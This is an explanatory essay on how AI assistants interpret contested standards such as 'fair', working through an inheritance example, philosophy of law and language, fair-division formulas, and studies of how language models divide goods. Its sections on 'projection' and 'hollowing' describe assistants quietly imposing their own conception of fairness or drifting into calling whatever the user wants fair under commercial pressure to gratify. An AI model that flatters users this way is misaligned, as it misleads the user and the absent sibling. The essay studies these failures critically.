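# How an AI assistant should interpret contested standards that users name, such as "fair", "unbiased", "halal" or "inclusive"

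## What a user asks for by naming a standard

Many requests to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude include a word that sets a standard for the result. People ask for a fair division, an unbiased summary, a halal dinner or an inclusive job advert. These standards are contested, meaning that informed people disagree about how to apply them correctly. An assistant has to rely on some interpretation of what the standard requires, whether or not it says so, and different interpretations can produce very different answers.

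A woman whose mother has died lists the belongings (a piano, a ring, a car and some boxes of photographs), adds a few lines about herself and her brother, and writes: "Split my mother's things fairly between us." She plays the piano and would like to keep it, and she nursed her mother for the last three years. Her brother lives further away and has less money than she does.

### A standard and a preference

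A user who asks an assistant to split belongings fairly between her and her brother invites a verdict that may go against her. A fair split might give the piano to her brother, and her disappointment would not be evidence that the split was unfair. If she had written "give me the piano" instead, the assistant would have needed to know only what she wanted, and the right answer would have changed if she changed her mind. A standard serves as an external check because it can lead to a verdict the user did not want.

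People have ordinary reasons to want a standard. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) observes that people who cooperate each prefer a larger share to a smaller one, so they need principles for choosing among the possible divisions. If they accept the same principles, they can settle even excessive claims from a common point of view. The woman may want to deal honestly with her brother, or to show him a proposal he could also accept, and a division that only records her wishes would not help her do either.

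Her request for fairness is in a sense one more preference, but the assistant cannot find out what is fair by working out which split she would enjoy most. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes a parallel point about how developers train models. They commonly use judgments from human annotators, who compare two answers and mark the better one. The paper argues that annotators are typically applying standards such as harmlessness rather than expressing what they would want as users, and that a model can learn an approximation of those standards from their choices. On this view, a general-purpose assistant should be aligned with the ideal of a good assistant rather than with one individual's preferences.

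*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives other reasons to doubt that satisfying preferences should be the central goal. Preferences can be irrational, contradict each other, and conflict with what would make the user flourish. The paper still expects assistants to respect what users say they want. "Give me the piano" is a legitimate request, but it is different from a request that names a standard such as "fair".

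The wording does not always show which of the two a user is making. "Fairly" can be just a polite word, and the woman might only mean "in a way that we won't fight about". An assistant has to judge from context and will sometimes be wrong.

### Concept and conception

If she does mean fairness, she and her brother may share the idea and still disagree about what it requires. Rawls, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, separates the concept of justice from conceptions of it. A conception is a worked-out set of principles for assigning rights and duties and for dividing benefits and burdens. The concept is the role these rival sets share. People with different conceptions can all agree that institutions are just when they draw no arbitrary distinctions between persons and strike a proper balance between competing claims, because each person interprets "arbitrary" and "proper" by their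 own principles.

Rawls was writing about the main institutions of a society, but the same structure applies to an estate. Hart's formula, which *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes, has a constant part, "Treat like cases alike", and a shifting criterion for deciding which cases are alike. If a daughter nursed her mother for three years and a son did not, someone who considers their cases alike will probably want equal shares by resale value, while someone who considers them different may want to credit the nursing. A third person would look at need, which favours the brother, and a fourth would give each sibling the things he or she cares about most.

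A fifth possibility is to let the two take turns choosing and accept the result. This is a procedural conception, about how people reach a decision, whereas the other four are substantive and concern the outcome. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* warns that procedures are less neutral than they appear. Strict turn-taking over the estate, for example, takes a position on what matters by giving no weight to the three years of nursing.

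Rawls concedes that the distinction between concept and conception "settles no important questions", and it does not single out one of these five. But the concept does rule out arbitrary distinctions, so a split that gives the woman everything because she happened to be the one typing fits no plausible conception of fairness.

### Contested, ambiguous and vague words

Words can be unclear in other ways, and the remedies differ. If the list includes "her glasses", the phrase is ambiguous because it could mean spectacles or drinking glasses, and one question to the woman clears it up. If she wants to deal with "the valuable pieces" first, "valuable" is vague. The ring qualifies and the tea towels do not, but the kitchen clock is a borderline case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) makes the same distinction between "bat", which is ambiguous, and "is bald", which is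 vague, and gives borderline cases as the hallmark of vagueness. It also distinguishes both from lack of detail, as when a man says he is going to visit one of his sisters without saying which.

"Fairly" is harder to interpret because people can disagree about even its central cases. Waldron describes this kind of dispute in *Is the Rule of Law an Essentially Contested Concept (in Florida)?*, taking up an idea of the philosopher W. B. Gallie. People hesitate over the shades between blue and green, but those who argue about democracy disagree even about the United States. Some regard it as a model case and others as a poor one, for instance because it lacks proportional representation or does too little to empower its worst-off members. Similarly, one sibling might offer a half-and-half split as the model of fairness, while the other might reject it outright.

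A user can decide what the first two kinds of word mean, but not the third. The woman can declare that "glasses" means spectacles, or that "valuable" starts at £200, and nobody can tell her she is mistaken. But if she declares that "fairly" means she gets the piano, her brother can tell her she is wrong about what is fair.

The categories overlap in practice. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, use "ambiguity" as an umbrella term and point out that a word can be unclear in two ways at once. "Harmful" may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and a reader who settles on emotional harm still has to decide how bad a case must be to count. Similarly, siblings who agree on shares of equal value still have to decide how close the two totals must be. That remaining question is a matter of vagueness, and an assistant can reasonably treat nearly equal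 totals as equal.

A contested standard still has meaning. Waldron (2021), in *The Rule of Law as an Essentially Contested Concept*, argues that being "essentially contested" is no reason to condemn a concept, and that a long history of dispute can serve the purposes for which people invoke it. Two siblings who argue about whether nursing should count are learning something about what they owe each other, and they could not have that argument if "fair" meant nothing.

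### Three readings

An assistant that has to apply a contested standard can take its reading from the user, from an authority or from itself.

The user's conception of a standard is what she takes it to require. The case for applying it is that she knows the family, may remember what her mother promised, and will have to live with the result, while no one has given the assistant the role of deciding what siblings owe each other. Gur-Arieh and colleagues add that people who are given interpretations suited to an average user lose the chance to fit the meaning to their own lives. Applying the user's conception can differ from giving her what she wants. A woman who believes in equal shares by value may find that this belief requires her to give up the piano, so her conception can still act as an external check on her wishes.

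An authoritative interpretation comes from a body or tradition that a community accepts as entitled to settle the matter, as many Muslims accept a halal certifier. For the estate, it might come from the mother's will, the country's inheritance law or the rules of the family's religion. Such an interpretation is public, so the brother can look it up, and neither sibling wrote it to suit the occasion. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that institutions usually settle meanings through recognisable procedures, with identifiable authors whom others can challenge or appeal against. This authority depends on acceptance, so if the brother has left the religion, its rules do not settle the matter for him. Similarly, a law can fix who is entitled to what without persuading either sibling that the result is fair.

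The assistant's own reading is the conception it applies when nobody has told it which to use. Often there is no will, agreed authority or stated view to follow, and the woman still wants an answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model must often pick one interpretation to be useful. A better reason than convenience is that she may have asked because she distrusts her own judgment, three months after a funeral, about a piano she badly wants. She may also have meant fairness itself rather than her present opinion of it, a possibility that the philosopher Ronald Dworkin made central to his treatment of such instructions. If so, an assistant that repeats her opinion back to her has not done what she asked.

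An assistant can also show several readings instead of choosing one, and give the reason for each: a split by resale value, one that credits the nursing, and one that favours the poorer sibling. This avoids what Gur-Arieh and colleagues call ambiguity collapse, the silent reduction of several legitimate meanings to one. The woman then has to choose, and may well choose the version that includes the piano.

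### Projection and hollowing

All of these options can fail in two ways. The first is projection, in which the assistant applies its own conception of the standard as if it were the user's or the only one. In the estate example, the assistant projects if it prices every item at resale value, divides the total in half, sends the piano to the brother and presents this as "the fair split". Equal value is a respectable conception of fairness, but the woman never chose it and cannot see that the assistant did. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe nearly the same thing as "normative smuggling", in which a model's criteria replace the user's reasons and the result looks neutral.

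Hollowing happens when a standard comes to permit whatever the user prefers. Waldron recounts how almost everyone in the fight over Florida's ballots after the 2000 presidential election appealed to the rule of law, on opposite sides of the same questions, until many listeners may have felt that the phrase meant little more than "Hooray for our side!" The political theorist Judith Shklar had already suggested that it had become meaningless. Waldron disagrees and traces the rival appeals to old and serious disagreements, such as whether persistent litigation honours the rule of law or undermines it. A disputed standard and a hollow one can therefore sound much the same from outside, and an assistant that sees only one party's messages may struggle to tell them apart.

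An assistant that tries not to project its own idea of fairness can end up calling whatever the user wants fair. Suppose the assistant has proposed the equal-value split, and the woman objects that she nursed her mother for three years. This is a serious consideration, so the assistant, wary of projection, moves the piano to her share. She then says that her mother promised her the ring, and promises matter too. When the assistant mentions her brother's lower income, she answers that need has nothing to do with inheritance, a view many thoughtful people hold. Each change is defensible on its own, but the final division matches her wish list and is still called "fair". It is hard to name the step at which the assistant should have stopped.

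An assistant that anticipated this could refuse to revise its first proposal. That would keep the external check, but only by treating the assistant's own initial conception of the standard as final, which is projection again.

Hart's formula suggests a partial test, which is whether the user will apply her criterion when it works against her. If three years of nursing earn a larger share, do ten years of paying the mother's heating bills earn one for the brother? If a promise decides who gets the ring, would a promise to him decide who gets the piano? If she accepts these consequences, she has a conception of fairness, but if she rejects them without a reason, she probably has only a preference. The test is far from foolproof, since a person can sincerely hold principles that favour her, and the assistant has heard only her side.

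Assistants face pressures in both directions. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* warns of commercial incentives to build products that gratify users in the short term. Agreeing that the piano is fairly hers would gratify the user in this way. Developers also train models to sound helpful, confident and decisive, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect that this pushes models towards a familiar category when they should express uncertainty.

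### Why the choice matters more for an assistant

A human adviser can fail in both of these ways. An aunt who believes that the child who nursed a parent should inherit the house may say so as if it were obvious. But she advises one family, which has known her opinions for decades, and another relative can usually disagree with her. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons to treat a language model differently. It is cheap and always available, so any tendency in how it interprets a word affects a vast number of requests. People may also be more likely to accept a model's polished reply as the answer than a person's view, which they treat as one input to their own thinking. And there is typically no procedure behind the reply that anyone could inspect or appeal against.

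If a million people ask for a fair split and the default gives no weight to care, carers lose out in all of those splits, though nobody decided that they should. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* makes the same point about automated decisions in welfare and hiring, where applying one criterion uniformly and at scale affects large groups. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) offers some evidence that the defaults differ from what people think. It found that language models apply a stricter threshold than people do when judging whether a share is acceptable, and that people's own judgments vary widely. Many users will therefore disagree with any single default. The paper advises designers to have the model report the criterion it applied, which in the estate example would take one sentence, such as "I have split by resale value and given no credit for care."

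Fitting the reading to each user is not a simple solution. The brother may also have an assistant, which may propose a different fair split after hearing his account. The siblings would then each have a document that describes its split as fair, but they would still disagree about how to divide the furniture. Gur-Arieh and colleagues worry about this outcome, in which people keep using the same word but no longer mean the same thing by it.

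The first of the ten cases is a philosopher's thought experiment about a father who tells his children to be fair. The next seven concern dividing goods, choosing between people from different groups, political neutrality, halal food, Shariah-compliant investments, inclusive writing, and ethical or sustainable purchases by AI agents (assistants that act for the user as well as answering questions). The ninth is a user who asks whether he behaved fairly, and the tenth is the assistant's choice between asking what a word means, assuming one reading, and showing several.

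## A father tells his children to be fair: the philosophical argument over whose conception governs

The example of the father comes from a 1972 essay by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin in The New York Review of Books, later reprinted in *Taking Rights Seriously*. President Nixon had promised to appoint "strict constructionists" to the Supreme Court, by which he meant judges who would enforce the law as it is and not bend it to suit their own convictions. Dworkin argued that some parts of the Constitution, read strictly, require judges to answer moral questions. He used the father's instruction to his children to show how a text could do that.

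### The father's instruction

Dworkin imagines himself as a father who tells his children that he expects them not to treat others unfairly. He has examples in mind, or could soon think of some, perhaps grabbing the largest slice of cake or leaving a younger cousin out of a game. He gives two reasons why the instruction covers more than these examples. First, he expects his children to apply it in situations he has not and could not have thought of. Second, he is ready to admit that he was wrong about a particular act. If one of them later convinces him that an act he considered fair when he spoke was unfair, he will say that his instruction covered that act from the start, not that he has changed it.

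The argument depends mostly on the father's readiness to accept correction. If he wanted his children to guess what he would think in each new situation, his instruction would also cover cases beyond his examples, but he would still be asking them to follow his opinion. If he accepts a correction as a better account of what he had already asked for, he cannot have been asking them to follow his opinion. Dworkin concludes that the father meant the family to follow the concept of fairness, rather than the specific conception of it he may have had in mind.

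On this account, a group shares a concept of unfairness when its members agree on many standard cases and use them to test disputed ones. They hold different conceptions when they explain the standard cases by different principles. Two of the children may agree that it was unfair to leave their cousin out of the game, one because he had the same claim to play as everybody else, and the other because being left out upset him so much. Both principles explain why leaving him out was unfair, but they lead to different answers when the car has one good window seat and the cousin badly wants it. The child who believes in equal claims will want to draw lots, while the other will want to give him the seat.

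The father could instead have laid down a conception of fairness, by listing his wishes about disputed cases or telling the children to decide hard ones by Jeremy Bentham's utilitarian ethics. His own view would then be, in Dworkin's words, "the heart of the matter". A child told to follow Bentham would have to do so to obey, even if she thought Bentham was wrong about fairness.

A child who receives the open instruction has to work out a conception of fairness and apply it. Dworkin stresses that the instruction sets a standard the child must try to meet and may fail to meet, so the child is not free to act as they like. A child's sincere belief that keeping the largest slice is fair does not make it fair. Copying the father does not guarantee fairness either. Dworkin gives the father's views "no special standing", though a sensible child would presumably treat them as evidence, since the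 father has had longer to think about fairness.

All of this depends on what the speaker would accept. Pomona College's *Dworkin vs. Scalia*, a set of course notes, records the objection that people do not talk in so open-ended a way, and often they don't. A father who says "be home at a reasonable hour" may well mean ten o'clock, and his teenager can't show that he meant midnight by arguing about what is reasonable. Dworkin's example shows that a speaker can ask for fairness itself, but we can't tell from the word alone whether a particular speaker has done so.

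### Scalia and the power of the interpreter

Dworkin was mainly concerned with clauses such as the Constitution's ban on "cruel and unusual punishments". Executions were routine when the ban became law. He wrote that this would settle whether the ban allows the death penalty if the framers had meant to lay down their own conception of cruelty. If they were instead appealing to the concept of cruelty, a court has to ask whether it can defend a conception that rules out the death penalty.

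Antonin Scalia, a Supreme Court justice, opposed this way of reading the Constitution. As an originalist, he held that a legal text keeps the meaning it had when it became law. In a 1995 lecture in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, he attacked the idea of a "Living Constitution" that changes to meet the needs of society. He complained that its supporters had no agreed guide to the changes and no chance of agreeing on one. A judge might consult opinion polls and talk radio, or Hume, Rawls, Mill or Aristotle, and would find as many camps as there are views of the good. Each justice would have to "decide for himself (under no standard I can discern)" when the death penalty had become unconstitutional. Scalia conceded that originalists also disagree, for instance about how an old text applies to new technology, but he thought they at least know what they are looking for.

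Applied to the family, the complaint is that the father has handed his authority to his children. Three children with different theories of fairness will follow different rules, and each will claim to be obeying him. Scalia would have asked what people at the time understood the father's words to mean. He would not have asked what the father privately had in mind, because he rejected the drafter's intention as a guide to both statutes and the Constitution.

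Scalia did not deny that "cruel" is an abstract word. Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020) explains that he took the original meaning of such phrases to be both "abstract" and "dated", so the word is general but late eighteenth-century practices limit what it covers. Dworkin thought that an abstract word states a principle, which later readers may understand better than the people who wrote it did. He did not object to starting from the original words. The New Republic's *Virtues and Verdicts* notes that he accepted "semantic originalism" but rejected Scalia's approach.

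Part of Scalia's attack does not apply to Dworkin, who warned in 1972 against saying that courts must keep up with changing ideas of cruelty. That wording suggests that judges have to alter the law, whereas Dworkin holds that the standard stays fixed and only people's understanding of it changes. The worry about who decides is harder to answer. Dworkin responds that a court must justify its reading with principles that connect the disputed case to clear ones. If it finds the death penalty cruel, it has to show what the death penalty has in common with the thumbscrew and the rack. A court cannot simply announce its conclusion, but two honest judges could both meet this requirement and still disagree, and Dworkin accepts that reasonable people differ over these clauses. Scalia is therefore right that an open instruction gives the interpreter considerable power.

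Scalia's remedy suits a constitution better than a father's instruction. He argued that a bill of rights exists to stop later generations from taking rights away, which is a reason to interpret it by the values of the time it was written. A father usually has no such purpose, and neither does someone who has just typed a request. But Scalia also predicted that once the public believes judges apply their own values, it will look for judges who share its values, and the majority will end up controlling the rights that protect people against it. This prediction does carry over to assistants. People who believe that assistants apply their own ideas of fairness might choose the one whose ideas suit them, and "fair" would no longer be an external check on what they want.

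### Whether the argument can end

Scalia took the lack of an agreed principle as a reason to stop looking for one. About forty years earlier, however, the philosopher W. B. Gallie had argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that people will inevitably dispute the proper use of certain concepts without end, but that these disputes are genuine because respectable arguments and evidence sustain them. His examples were art, democracy, social justice and adherence to a religion.

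He explains the idea with an imaginary championship in a game something like skittles. It has no points, judges or seasons, and the title belongs to whichever team plays the game best. One team specialises in speed, others in direction, height, swerve or spin. The fast team's supporters think it has shown everyone what bowling really is. Supporters of the other teams know about this claim and reject it, and each group tries to convert the rest to its team and its idea of good play.

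Gallie lists seven conditions, and the first four concern the concept itself. It must be appraisive, so that applying it credits someone with a valued achievement. The achievement must be internally complex, and people must be able to describe it in rival ways by ranking its parts differently. It must also be open, so that changing circumstances can modify what counts as achieving it in ways nobody can predict. The fifth condition is that people who use the concept know that others contest their use and have some appreciation of the others' criteria.

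The last two conditions separate such concepts from confusion, in which people argue over one word without noticing that they mean different things by it. First, all the users must accept the authority of an original exemplar, such as a past team whose play every present team is trying to continue. Second, it must be plausible that the competition among users sustains or develops what the exemplar achieved.

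Fairness seems to meet the first four conditions easily. Gallie finds two main descriptions of social justice. One rests on merit, so that deserving individuals receive what is due to them. The other rests on cooperation, so that people who work together all receive what they need for a worthwhile life. He thinks any morality worthy of the name contains both, and he points out that adults sometimes encourage children to show their worth and sometimes to pitch in for the family. On this view, the father has probably taught his children both conceptions of fairness before he tells them to be fair.

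The requirement of an exemplar is more doubtful. For democracy, Gallie can point to a long tradition of revolts and reforms, but he names no exemplar for social justice, and he admits that none of his examples fits all seven conditions precisely. Pennanen goes much further in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (2021), judging that earlier efforts to show convincingly that any essentially contested concepts exist "have arguably failed". He keeps the idea but drops the claim that a special structure inside a concept generates the dispute. He looks instead at how people use such concepts to persuade one another where reasonable people can disagree.

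An assistant would therefore be rash to tell a user that philosophers have proved disputes about fairness to be endless. The assistant's problem arises even if all we know is that informed people disagree about fairness now. Gallie's thesis also doesn't imply that all answers are equally good. He describes a supporter wavering between two teams who changes sides after one impressive performance. This change of mind can be rational given what the supporter already valued. More committed supporters can also recognise the performance's force, though it might only unsettle them. If Gallie's thesis is right, a person who sees that a concept is contested should treat rival uses as having "permanent potential critical value" for her own.

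### Sharing a subject without sharing a definition

For people to disagree about fairness, they have to be talking about the same thing. Rawls holds that they share the concept and differ only over how to interpret the terms that define it. Brun, in *Re-Engineering Contested Concepts*, accepts that this is true of some debates. People who argue about enfranchisement can agree that it means having voting rights while disagreeing about who should have them. In other debates, people dispute the supposed core of the concept too. Philosophers disagree, for example, about the logical structure of freedom, including whether "free" describes a person alone or a relation between a person and other things. Working out a theory can also reveal that the original concept was inconsistent or too vague, so the theorist has to revise it.

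Brun proposes that the parties need only a shared starting point, made up of the word's ordinary use and some shared commitments. Each then develops an account through reflective equilibrium, adjusting general principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. The parties may end up with different concepts without having talked past each other, provided they can show in practice that they began from the same place. Agreement on a few clear cases might be enough, such as that Sweden is democratic and North Korea is not.

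This criticism affects Rawls's definition more than it affects the father, because Dworkin had already relied on standard cases as benchmarks. But it complicates the children's task, since a child who thinks hard about fairness may end up rejecting one of the benchmarks too. It also means that an assistant does not need a definition of fairness to help the woman dividing her mother's belongings with her brother. It can start from judgments both siblings would probably accept, such as that hiding the ring would be unfair, and reason from there about the piano.

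### Arthritis and fairness

The surrounding community might instead fix what a word means. The philosopher Tyler Burge gave the best-known argument of this kind in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979). Burge imagines a man who has many true beliefs about his arthritis, such as that he has had it for years and that it is worse in his wrists than in his ankles. The man then comes to believe it has spread to his thigh. His doctor explains that it can't have, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man accepts the correction and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

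Burge then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history, in a community where doctors and everyone else use "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh. There his statement would be true, and he would be thinking about whatever the wider word covers, not about arthritis. The man is internally the same in both cases, so Burge concludes that what he thinks depends partly on how the people around him use words. The patient in the first case was talking about arthritis despite his mistake, which fits with his deference to the doctor.

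If "fair" worked in the same way, an assistant could find out how competent speakers use the word and correct users as the doctor corrects his patient. It can do this to a limited extent. For example, any adult can correct a small child who uses "fair" to mean "what I want", because she has misunderstood the word.

The comparison does not hold in other cases. The patient defers because he accepts that doctors know what arthritis is. Judges, priests, economists and philosophers all have views about fairness, and some have studied it all their lives, but there is no group that everyone else accepts as the authority on it. A brother could learn that most philosophers favoured his sister's split and still call it unfair without being confused.

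Majority usage has no such standing either. Someone can sensibly say "everybody here calls this fair, and it isn't", and reformers have often said similar things. *Dignified Morality* quotes Dworkin's remark that "justice is our critic not our mirror" to explain why political philosophers should not derive their principles from what citizens generally believe. Communities may also differ in how they use the word, so someone would have to choose which to consult. A language model has learned the word from the writing of many communities, so its sense of ordinary usage may not match that of any community the siblings belong to.

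### Arguing about how to use the word

If the brother uses "fair" to mean equal value and the sister uses it to mean a division that credits care, both could be speaking truly. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argue in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013) that such speakers can still disagree, because using a word in competing ways can itself be a way of arguing about how everyone should use it. They call this metalinguistic negotiation.

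One example is a dispute over whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete. Both sides may know everything relevant about the horse's races and training, and ordinary usage may not settle the question. They are then arguing about whether "athlete" ought to cover horses. The answer matters because being called an athlete can bring honours, such as a place on a list of the century's greatest athletes. Similarly, once a family calls a division fair, it expects its members to stop complaining, so an argument over the word "fair" is partly an argument over what the siblings will have to accept.

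One objection is that the siblings do not think they are arguing about a word. The brother would say that an unfair split stays unfair whatever anyone calls it. Plunkett and Sundell reply that speakers may not notice what kind of dispute they are having, and they suggest that their account could fit many such disputes, without claiming that it fits all of them. It fits Dworkin's father rather badly, because when his child convinces him, he believes he has learned something about an act and says that his old instruction already covered it. Someone who had merely agreed to use a word in a new way would have less reason to say that.

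The two accounts suggest different risks when an assistant labels one proposal "the fair split". If Dworkin is right, the assistant may be mistaken about fairness. If the siblings are negotiating over how to use the word, the assistant has taken a side, probably without either of them noticing. Calling the proposal "a split by equal resale value" avoids both problems and lets the siblings argue about whether it is fair.

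### From the children to an assistant

Dworkin's example gives an assistant a reason not to treat "fairly" as a request to apply the user's present opinion. Suppose the brother later persuades the woman that nursing their mother should not decide who gets the ring. If she would then say that she had wanted a fair split all along, she was appealing to the concept, and an assistant that merely applied her earlier opinion would have served her badly. If she instead writes "fairly, by which I mean equal value", she has laid down a conception, and the assistant should apply it, even if it also mentions a doubt. Developers who write "be fair" into their models' rules face the same choice between naming a concept and laying down a conception.

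The example also supports requiring the assistant to give reasons. If it gives weight to the three years of nursing, it should be able to connect this to a case the woman already accepts, as Dworkin's court has to connect the death penalty to the rack. She might agree that a sibling who paid the whole funeral bill should get the money back before anyone divides the rest. She can then judge whether unpaid care is similar enough.

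But a father is bringing up his children, which gives him a reason to leave the interpretation to them that a user doesn't have with an assistant. A nine-year-old who decides clumsily who gets the window seat is practicing a skill she will need all her life, and her father may prefer that to a better decision of his own. Users don't ask an assistant to divide an inheritance so that it can mature. Dworkin does not rely on this point, since his argument concerns what the father means, but it helps explain why the open instruction sounds so natural in a family.

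The two cases also differ in who is responsible. The children are responsible for their own conduct, and their father can blame them if they treat their cousin badly. The assistant is carrying out the woman's task. She will send the proposal to her brother, and she will have to face him at Christmas if he finds it insulting. The person who answers for a decision has a strong claim to be the one who makes it, so the assistant should offer its own reading of "fair" as a suggestion she can reject. She is also present while the assistant works, whereas the father is not in the playground when the children have to decide.

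An assistant can leave the decision to her without believing that fairness is only a matter of taste. Dworkin distinguishes two reasons a judge might leave moral questions to elected politicians. Sceptics do so because they think there are no moral rights for a court to find. Those who believe in deference think such rights exist but that another institution should decide what they are. An assistant can defer to the woman in this second way, accepting that some splits are fairer than others but that the choice belongs to her and her brother.

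Dworkin opposed deference to the majority in constitutional cases because it makes the majority a judge in its own cause. Deferring to the woman has the same problem, since she stands to gain the piano. Dworkin's solution was an independent court with power over the majority, but an assistant has no such authority in this family. The brother has not agreed to give it that role, and it has heard only his sister's account. The assistant can still tell her what he is likely to object to, and it can decline to call a division fair if it cannot find a principle that supports the division.

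## "Divide it fairly": sharing goods between people

Economists and computer scientists who study fair division have written formulas that define exactly what several conceptions of fairness require. The formulas don't settle which conception two siblings should accept, but researchers can ask a language model to divide a list of goods fairly and use the formulas to check which conception its answer fits.

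### Five conceptions as formulas

Each person first gives each item a number to show how much they value it. The usual model assumes that a bundle is worth the sum of its items, which is wrong for someone who wants the piano only if the stool comes with it. In the formulas, vᵢ(S) is the value that person i puts on a bundle S, Aᵢ is the bundle that person i receives, M is the set of all the goods, and n is the number of people.

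| Conception | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Envy-freeness | Nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own. | vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ) for every i and j |
| Proportionality | By their own numbers, each person gets at least one nth of the whole. | vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(M) / n for every i |
| Maximin share | Each person gets at least what they could secure by sorting the goods into n piles and keeping the worst one. | vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ max min vᵢ(Tₖ) for every i, with the maximum over all ways of sorting M into piles T₁ to Tₙ and the minimum over the piles |
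| Equal value (equitability) | Everyone values their own bundle equally, or as nearly so as the goods allow. | Minimise (largest vᵢ(Aᵢ) − smallest vᵢ(Aᵢ)) |
| Greatest total welfare | The values people put on their own bundles add up to as much as possible. | Maximise v₁(A₁) + … + vₙ(Aₙ) |

The maximin share resembles the rule that one child cuts the cake and chooses last. She expects to get the smallest piece, so she makes it as large as she can.

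If people hand out all the goods, an envy-free division is always proportional, because someone who thinks no other bundle is better than hers must think hers is at least average. A proportional division also gives everyone their maximin share, because the worst of n piles can't be worth more than the average pile.

### Ana and Ben

Ana values a piano at 100, a car at 60 and a painting at 30. Ben values them at 40, 30 and 20. They can divide all three items between them in eight ways.

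| Ana gets | Ben gets | Ana's value | Ben's value | Total | Gap | Who envies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| everything | nothing | 190 | 0 | 190 | 190 | Ben |
| piano, car | painting | 160 | 20 | 180 | 140 | Ben |
| piano, painting | car | 130 | 30 | 160 | 100 | Ben |
| piano | car, painting | 100 | 50 | 150 | 50 | nobody |
| car, painting | piano | 90 | 40 | 130 | 50 | both |
| car | piano, painting | 60 | 60 | 120 | 0 | Ana |
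| painting | piano, car | 30 | 70 | 100 | 40 | Ana |
| nothing | everything | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 | Ana |

Three readings of "fairly" lead to three different divisions. Maximizing total welfare means giving Ana everything, because she puts a higher number on every item than Ben does. The only envy-free division gives Ana the piano and Ben the other two items. She values the piano at 100 and his bundle at 90, while he values his bundle at 50 and the piano at 40. Dividing the items so that both get equal value means giving Ana only the car and Ben the rest, since each then has a share they value at 60. Ana would much rather have Ben's share, which she values at 130.

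Proportionality requires at least 95 for Ana and 45 for Ben, and only the envy-free division meets both conditions. The maximin share requires slightly less. Ana's most even split puts the piano in one pile and the car and painting in the other, so her share is 90, the value of the less valuable pile. The same method gives Ben a share of 40. This standard also permits the reverse division, in which Ben has the piano, even though both would want to swap.

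Ana's numbers add up to 190 and Ben's to 90, perhaps because she cares more about these things, or perhaps because she has more money and wrote down what she would pay. The reason matters for equal value and total welfare, which compare one person's numbers with another's. Envy-freeness, proportionality and the maximin share use only a person's own numbers to evaluate that person's bundle. If Ana and Ben each had to spread 1,000 points over the three items, the greatest total welfare would come from giving Ana the piano and Ben the rest, which is the division envy-freeness already gives with the original numbers.

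The scale also matters if someone exaggerates. Under greatest total welfare, Ben could get everything by tripling his numbers. Under equal value, Ana would lose by doubling hers, because the painting would then seem to be worth so much to her that the rule would give her nothing else. An assistant that takes both sets of numbers from one sibling should probably be wary of any rule that compares one sibling's numbers with the other's.

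Money can sometimes reconcile the three answers. If the numbers are in pounds and Ana can afford it, she could keep all three items and pay Ben £95. Each of them would then be £95 better off, neither would want to swap, and the total would still be £190.

### What models do when told to be fair

*Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2026) tested three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on problems like this. Most of the problems were artificial, typically with five people and fifteen goods, and the researchers generated 200 for each setting. They added 4,835 real problems from Spliddit, a fair-division website where each person's values add up to 1,000. The standard prompt listed everyone's values and asked the model to allocate the goods "fairly", without defining the word. The model had to reply with only the allocation and no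 reasoning.

On average, the three models achieved 92% to 94% of the greatest possible total welfare but scored only 8% to 15% on envy-freeness. A score of 15% means that the person with the strongest complaint thinks their own bundle is worth 15% as much as the bundle they envy.

An envy-free division of whole items often doesn't exist, so the researchers concentrated on a weaker measure, envy-freeness up to one good, which allows envy if removing a single item from the envied bundle would end it. Such a division always exists, but the models scored only 17% to 36%. The researchers also ran an established algorithm that maximises the product of people's values instead of their sum. It scored 100% on the weaker measure and 67% on full envy-freeness, and achieved 86% of the greatest possible total welfare. The models' divisions produced six to eight percentage points more welfare than the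 algorithm's, but much more envy. For Ana and Ben, the algorithm would choose the envy-free division, where the product is 100 × 50 = 5,000.

The models' scores on the weaker measure fell quickly as the gap between people's total values grew, and Ana's and Ben's totals differ. Describing the goods as heirlooms and the people as siblings whose parent had died made little difference, though Cookson and colleagues suspect that a fuller account of the family might. An assistant with the same tendency could give Ana everything and call the result fair. A utilitarian could defend that conception of fairness, but Ben never agreed to it, so the assistant would be projecting its own conception onto the request.

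The tendency may come partly from how the researchers asked the question. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) found that several models were more likely to give each item to whoever valued it most when they had to answer in a fixed format from the start. Such a format encourages the model to look for the best recipient of each item in turn. The study by Cookson, Ebadian and Shah also did not cover models that reason at length before they answer. In an earlier draft, *Don't Try This at Home*, they mention leaving out OpenAI's o1 models because their reasoning cost too much.

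### When the user names the conception

A user who writes "fairly, by which I mean equal value" has defined fairness, but the assistant still has to find a division that fits the definition. Hosseini and Khanna tested whether models can do this. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro ten problems that the economists Herreiner and Puppe had put to people in a 2007 questionnaire, and asked each model to solve each problem 100 times.

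When the researchers asked only for the fairest division, about 31% of people's answers made the shares as equal in value as possible, compared with 6.5% to 8.5% of the models' answers. In one problem with three people and four items, a third of the human answers gave each person a bundle worth exactly 45. GPT-4o proposed that division once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. People maximised total welfare in 12% of their answers, while the models did so in 17% to 36%.

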